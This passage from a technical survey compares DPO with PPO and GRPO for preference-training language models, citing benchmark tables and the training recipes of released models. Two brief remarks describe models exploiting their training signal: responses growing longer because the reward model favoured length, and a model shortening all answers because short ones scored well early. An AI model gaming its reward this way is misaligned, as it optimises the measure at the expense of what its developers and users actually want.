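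Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response, the gap remained on some tasks, but shuffled online data removed most of it. How much the order of the pairs matters may therefore depend on the loss. The team tested only models from the older T5 family, not state-of-the-art ones.

### How fresh the data need to be

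In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the DPO loss, and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the responses. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary user requests.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
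|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not tested |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |

The offline runs used responses generated by the starting model and labelled by the same program or reward model as in the other runs. The other runs therefore did better because their data was refreshed, not because they used a different loss or labeller. On mathematics tasks, refreshing the data every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing it after every update. This matches Tang and colleagues' result for light shuffling, and it makes iterative DPO more efficient, because many machines can generate a large batch of responses at once.

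The mathematics runs also show that online DPO doesn't need a learned reward model if a program can check the answers. The chat runs used a reward model both to label the pairs and to choose the best checkpoint. Their scores depended heavily on which version of GPT-4 was the judge. With a different version, the online model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 83.1 to 62.8 and the offline model's from 53.2 to 39.4, though the online model was still clearly ahead.

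### When a model's own responses aren't enough

Later work suggests that the best source of data depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train three models on either UltraFeedback's responses or the models' own. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets, so neither source had the advantage of a better labeller. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

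| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Offline | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Offline, then offline | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Offline, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

In the first round, Llama improved three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on UltraFeedback's. Zephyr improved less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr improved much more from its own responses than from another round of offline data.

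Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely produces a good answer, so the labeller usually has to choose between poor ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had extensive post-training, which would explain why it was ready to learn from its own responses from the start.

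*InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar split. Pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct trained a basic Mistral model better than its own responses did. On-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions. The reward model scored the stronger model's text higher, but this did not make up for how far the text was from what these two models would write.

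The type of task may also matter. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) varied only the data source under DPO and reports that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Lanchantin and colleagues saw on ordinary user requests, unless those gains arose partly because the reward model and the GPT-4 judges favor similar responses.

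A more recent test favours on-policy data. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, compared training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own responses with training it on responses from the 3-billion-parameter Aya, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. With its own responses, EuroLLM beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With Aya's, it gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters, not its quality, but Aya is a much smaller model and may also have written worse responses.

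Developers can combine sources of responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which the model writes one batch of responses before training starts or resumes, and developers mix these with an existing dataset. A judge then has to label only one batch, though its responses become less representative of the model's current output as training continues.

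## Direct comparisons and use in released models

Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning have reached different conclusions about which trains the better model. Most change the training data or the amount of tuning along with the loss, so the loss alone rarely explains the result. DPO did better in the first tests, but larger ones in 2024 found PPO better. Newer experiments mostly compare DPO with GRPO, a simpler variant of PPO.

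### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues ran three tests on models of up to about 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the true reward was known. The team trained policies with DPO at four values of $\beta$ and with PPO at four target KL divergences, and scored them after every 100 updates. At every KL divergence, DPO earned a higher reward than PPO.

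DPO also outperformed versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly as their reward, including one with extra tuning. The KL-penalised optimum has the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so a perfect optimiser with the true reward could not have done worse than DPO. The PPO runs must therefore have stopped well short of their optimum. This is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on a small model with a simple reward, but it doesn't show that the best result PPO can achieve is worse.

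The second test used Reddit post summaries and human preferences about them. DPO and PPO both started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model after SFT. At each method's best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases and PPO's in about 57%. The team hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$, so the result may understate what DPO could do.

People compared the two models' summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The standard error is about three percentage points if the judgements were independent, but some pairs of summaries had several judges, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries in 54% of cases when the prompt mentioned conciseness and in 47% when it didn't, so a lead this small can depend on the wording of the judge's instructions.

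The gap was wider when the two models summarised news articles, which were absent from both models' preference training. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries in 36% of cases and PPO's in 26%. PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, but these evidently didn't improve its news summaries.

The third test, on dialogue, did not include a proper PPO run. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They also tried a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they used best-of-128 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 128 responses and a reward model picks one. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better. That method is a strong baseline, but it keeps the KL divergence from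 the SFT model below about 3.9, whereas PPO can move much further. The dialogue test is therefore weak evidence about how DPO compares with well-tuned PPO.

### A better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with their improved version of PPO, described earlier, on Llama-2-7B and the same Anthropic dialogue data. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 100 test queries, with each pair shown in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the pair counted as a tie. In a separate human evaluation, four people judged each pair.

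| Comparison | Judge | PPO preferred | Tie | DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

PPO did better in all four rows, but the test was small. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as 42 to 30 would appear about one time in six. Iterative DPO came closer to PPO than ordinary DPO did, which fits the evidence that training on fresh responses helps.

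The tuning also favoured PPO. The team searched over batch sizes for DPO but tried only a narrow range of $\beta$. The reward-model scores given earlier showed a clearer lead for PPO. When the team trained on a subset of the preference data, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell to 0.544, barely above SFT's 0.532.

PPO's largest advantage was on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems with hidden tests. For each problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on the public examples and submitted up to 10.

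| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

PPO trained the model on programs the model generated throughout training, rewarding those that passed the tests. DPO used correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Because both the data and the loss differed, the table can't show how much each contributed to the difference in results. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, since a correct program and an incorrect one often share most of their text.

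On APPS, the other programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO, which narrows the difference in data. The table shows how many introductory problems each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but it did slightly worse than SFT on the smallest model. The training data still differed somewhat, because iterative DPO relied on the dataset's own solutions for some problems. The team's PPO recipe worked much better than its DPO recipes on programming, but the results don't show whether DPO could have matched PPO with equally fresh data.

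### Separating the data, the reward model and the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT, they trained with DPO directly on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, then trained the policy on the same prompts. Both methods therefore had the same labels, although PPO also generated new responses.

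The team tuned both methods in pilot runs, trying three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and varying the KL coefficient, batch size and number of passes for PPO. DPO worked best at $\beta = 0.01$, one tenth of the value Xu and colleagues used. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

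| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues (HH-RLHF) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the data. With DPO, switching from the worst of these datasets to the best raised the average score by 6.3 points.

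PPO led DPO by an average of 2.9 points in programming and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but this lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO models were much more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

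Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's UltraFeedback average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When PPO also used prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT. These prompts needed no new preference labels, which is a practical advantage of PPO. A broader mixture of extra mathematics and programming prompts didn't improve the overall average.

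A check with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a similar result. DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead in this test, but the table of results has PPO ahead.)

PPO outperformed DPO but was much slower to train. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, and DPO skips that step. A developer choosing between the two in 2024 could reasonably have used DPO and put the effort saved into better preference data.

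### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Since 2024, much of the work on reinforcement learning for language models has moved from PPO to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO that year in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training a model for mathematics. GRPO keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value network. Instead, it compares several responses to the same prompt, as *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

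1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model or a program gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The policy trains on all the responses. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

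Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

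The objective that GRPO maximises is PPO's clipped term, averaged first over the tokens of each response and then over the group. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the factor by which the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ has changed since sampling. Developers often subtract a KL penalty as well. Some versions change the normalisation. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, don't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the response, and found training less stable when they did normalise by length.

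GRPO is closely related to DPO. Take a group of two answers, one correct and one wrong, and use the version without normalisation. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first update moves the weights in the direction

$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

A DPO update has the same direction as a GRPO update on the same pair of responses, but its size differs because DPO multiplies it by $\beta$ and by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The main remaining difference is that GRPO samples responses from the current policy, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. With larger groups, GRPO also trains on every response, while DPO usually trains on one pair.

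### Open-ended requests

Lanchantin and colleagues compared GRPO with both offline and online DPO, so the effect of the loss can be separated from the effect of data freshness. For ordinary user requests, they trained GRPO from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, with the same 1,000 prompts and reward model, as in the DPO runs described earlier. In the results below, GPT-4-1106 judged AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judged ArenaHard.

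| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored higher on one benchmark and GRPO on the other, and both gaps were larger than the reported uncertainty. Moving from offline to online DPO added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on ArenaHard, so training on fresh responses mattered more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Comparing GRPO only with offline DPO would have made the improvement look like a benefit of reinforcement learning, even though DPO could also achieve it.

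The experiment used one starting model. Both methods had the same learning rate, but the KL coefficient was 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and the same coefficient has different effects in the two methods. Responses tended to get longer during training because the reward model favoured length. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, and the team considered length when choosing checkpoints, but the scores may still partly reflect exploitation of the reward model.

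Evidence from 2026 on open-ended tasks is thinner. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tests its own method, DAR, on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo judged responses to 1,000 test prompts from models trained with three random seeds. DAR beat online DPO, which needed much longer training. In a separate comparison of reward scores, GRPO roughly matched DAR on harmlessness, and both beat PPO. The two comparisons use different measures, so they don't show how online DPO compares with GRPO. Researchers testing their own method also have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals.

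### Tasks with checkable answers

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO had almost the same average accuracy on mathematics, measured over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The team also trained GRPO with groups of 4, 8 and 12 responses. Its Math500 accuracy was 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% respectively, so there was no gain beyond 8. Training DPO on every combination of a correct and a wrong answer, instead of one random pair, made little difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to this version. Using only two responses reduces memory use during the training step, but online DPO still has to sample enough answers to find one correct and one wrong.

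Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and the team made it more stable by raising a constant in the optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are small. In the mathematics runs, they also had to update the reference model regularly, because otherwise answers could become extremely short and accuracy fell. Short answers were more likely to be correct early in training, and the model apparently learned to shorten everything. Both online DPO and GRPO also made the model's choice of next token much less varied. Adding an SFT term didn't help, probably because the preferred answers weren't losing much probability without it.

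Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a larger advantage for reinforcement learning. He trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, using the same code and settings for both methods. DPO trained on fixed pairs of answers that the model had generated beforehand, while SGRPO, a GRPO variant, sampled new answers during training. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SGRPO |
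|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |

SGRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on the larger model but trailed slightly on the smaller one. Li didn't run SGRPO on the 3- or 7-billion-parameter models, so his main finding, that the ranking of methods changes with model size, doesn't extend to GRPO. Two other GRPO variants did badly, scoring 39.6% and 5.2% on the larger model.

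Much of this difference may come from formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the five methods tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored within about half a point of each other, and SGRPO dropped from first place to fourth. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the scorer accepted answers in any format but 10.7% when it required the exact format. Li also used the same learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout, rather than tuning them for each method. As in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, online sampling and the loss changed together.

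When the starting model is already strong, an easy benchmark can't separate DPO from online GRPO. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) starts from a model that scores 94.0% on GSM8K. After training, it scored 94.2% with DPO and 93.7% with online GRPO, while SFT and an offline version of GRPO lowered the score to about 87%. On AIME 2026, a harder competition, GRPO scored 20.0% and DPO 13.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The drop with offline GRPO is more informative, because it shows that GRPO lacked the advantage people usually attribute to its loss function when it was trained on a fixed set of responses.

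Industrial tasks often fall between open-ended requests and questions with one correct answer. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to interpret players' searches. It compares GRPO with GR-DPO, an offline method that also learns from groups of responses but samples them once from the SFT model. When the reward was a single score for search results, GRPO raised it to 0.750 and GR-DPO to 0.732, and the final search rankings were nearly identical. When the reward combined several components, GRPO became unstable. Normalising each component separately removed the instability but made the rankings substantially worse. Offline training was the safer choice here, but this is only one application.

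*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports a similar experience from a smaller project that adapted a Llama model to statistics. Its developers tried three GRPO configurations, found them unstable and switched to DPO, which gave better results. They didn't tune the two methods equally, so the results are better evidence of how much effort GRPO can take than of how well it can perform.

### When one kind of training undoes another

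Developers usually want a model that does well on both open-ended requests and checkable problems. Lanchantin and colleagues tested online DPO for this purpose by training on user requests, on mathematics, or on both in different orders. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
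| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on user requests last wiped out the gains in mathematics and left the model worse than when it started. The reverse order preserved most of the gains from both stages. These runs all used the same loss, so the order alone had a large effect. It therefore matters when developers used DPO in training a released model, as well as whether they used it.

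### From Zephyr to Llama 3

DPO's first widely noticed success was Zephyr, which Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face released in October 2023. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT on synthetic conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, without reinforcement learning. A month later, the Allen Institute for AI used the same two stages for Tülu 2 and extended them to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Tülu 2 also used Zephyr's low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which Ivison and colleagues later found best in their own search. They also list Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct among the strong early models trained with DPO.

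Meta then used DPO on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Each round began with people comparing responses from recent models, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. The current model then generated several responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best for SFT. Meta applied DPO after SFT. Llama 3 kept a reward model, but used it to select SFT examples instead of as a target for reinforcement learning.

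Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss to keep preferred responses from losing probability. It also left formatting tokens out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected responses, so DPO had pushed their probability up and down at the same time, which led to repeated text and responses that ended abruptly.

Meta reported that it had also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta's judgement is notable because it had the resources to run either method, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, since Meta didn't publish a detailed comparison.

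### DPO alongside reinforcement learning

Tülu 3, which Lambert and colleagues released in November 2024, added a third stage. After SFT, the team used DPO to train the model on general preferences, with preference pairs that included its own responses. Their DPO loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. They then used PPO for skills with reliable rewards, training on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check, with no learned reward model for these tasks.

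Reinforcement learning became more prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale GRPO. Its published recipe combines SFT and reinforcement learning without a DPO stage. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 (2024) describes offline DPO followed by GRPO, but its Qwen3 report (2025) describes reinforcement learning without DPO.

Other developers kept DPO but changed when they used it in training. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, and then a light DPO stage to improve response quality.

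OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, kept Tülu 3's training order. Its Instruct model and its reasoning model, Think, both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning based on GRPO. For some preference pairs, the team took the preferred response from a large Qwen 3 model and the dispreferred one from a very small one, so the difference in quality was clear without a judge. These pairs are far from on-policy, but the model later trains on its own responses during reinforcement learning.

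*WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect a model's training data, repeats the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with the released data. Its DPO stage makes one pass through the preference pairs with a $\beta$ of 5. This value would be extremely high in the ordinary DPO loss, but it makes sense if the loss averages log-ratios over tokens, as Tülu 3's does. For two 200-token responses, it would then equal an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.025. The GRPO stage starts from the DPO model and runs for 450 steps with groups of eight responses.

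Mistral released its Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in December 2025. It trained them using online DPO instead of DPO on fixed preference pairs. The instruction-following versions went through SFT and then online DPO, and the reasoning versions had a GRPO stage between the two.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 (2023) | SFT, DPO |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of SFT and DPO |
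| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, PPO on checkable tasks |
| Llama 4 (2025) | SFT, online reinforcement learning, DPO |
| OLMo 3 Instruct and Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning based on GRPO |
| Ministral 3 Instruct (2025) | SFT, online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (2025) | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |

Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 apply DPO before reinforcement learning, while Llama 4 and the Ministral reasoning models apply it after. Putting DPO first gives reinforcement learning a better model to start from, while putting it last can improve the style of a model that has learned mainly to get correct answers. The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues suggests that putting DPO last risks losing some mathematical ability. A short final stage with carefully chosen data may avoid this, but they didn't test one.

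Some specialised models still use DPO as their final stage because reinforcement learning would cost too much. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to investigate questions, and each attempt can involve a long series of searches. After SFT, the model generated several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. This produced about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. DPO could reuse these recorded attempts, whereas online reinforcement learning would have had to run new searches throughout training.
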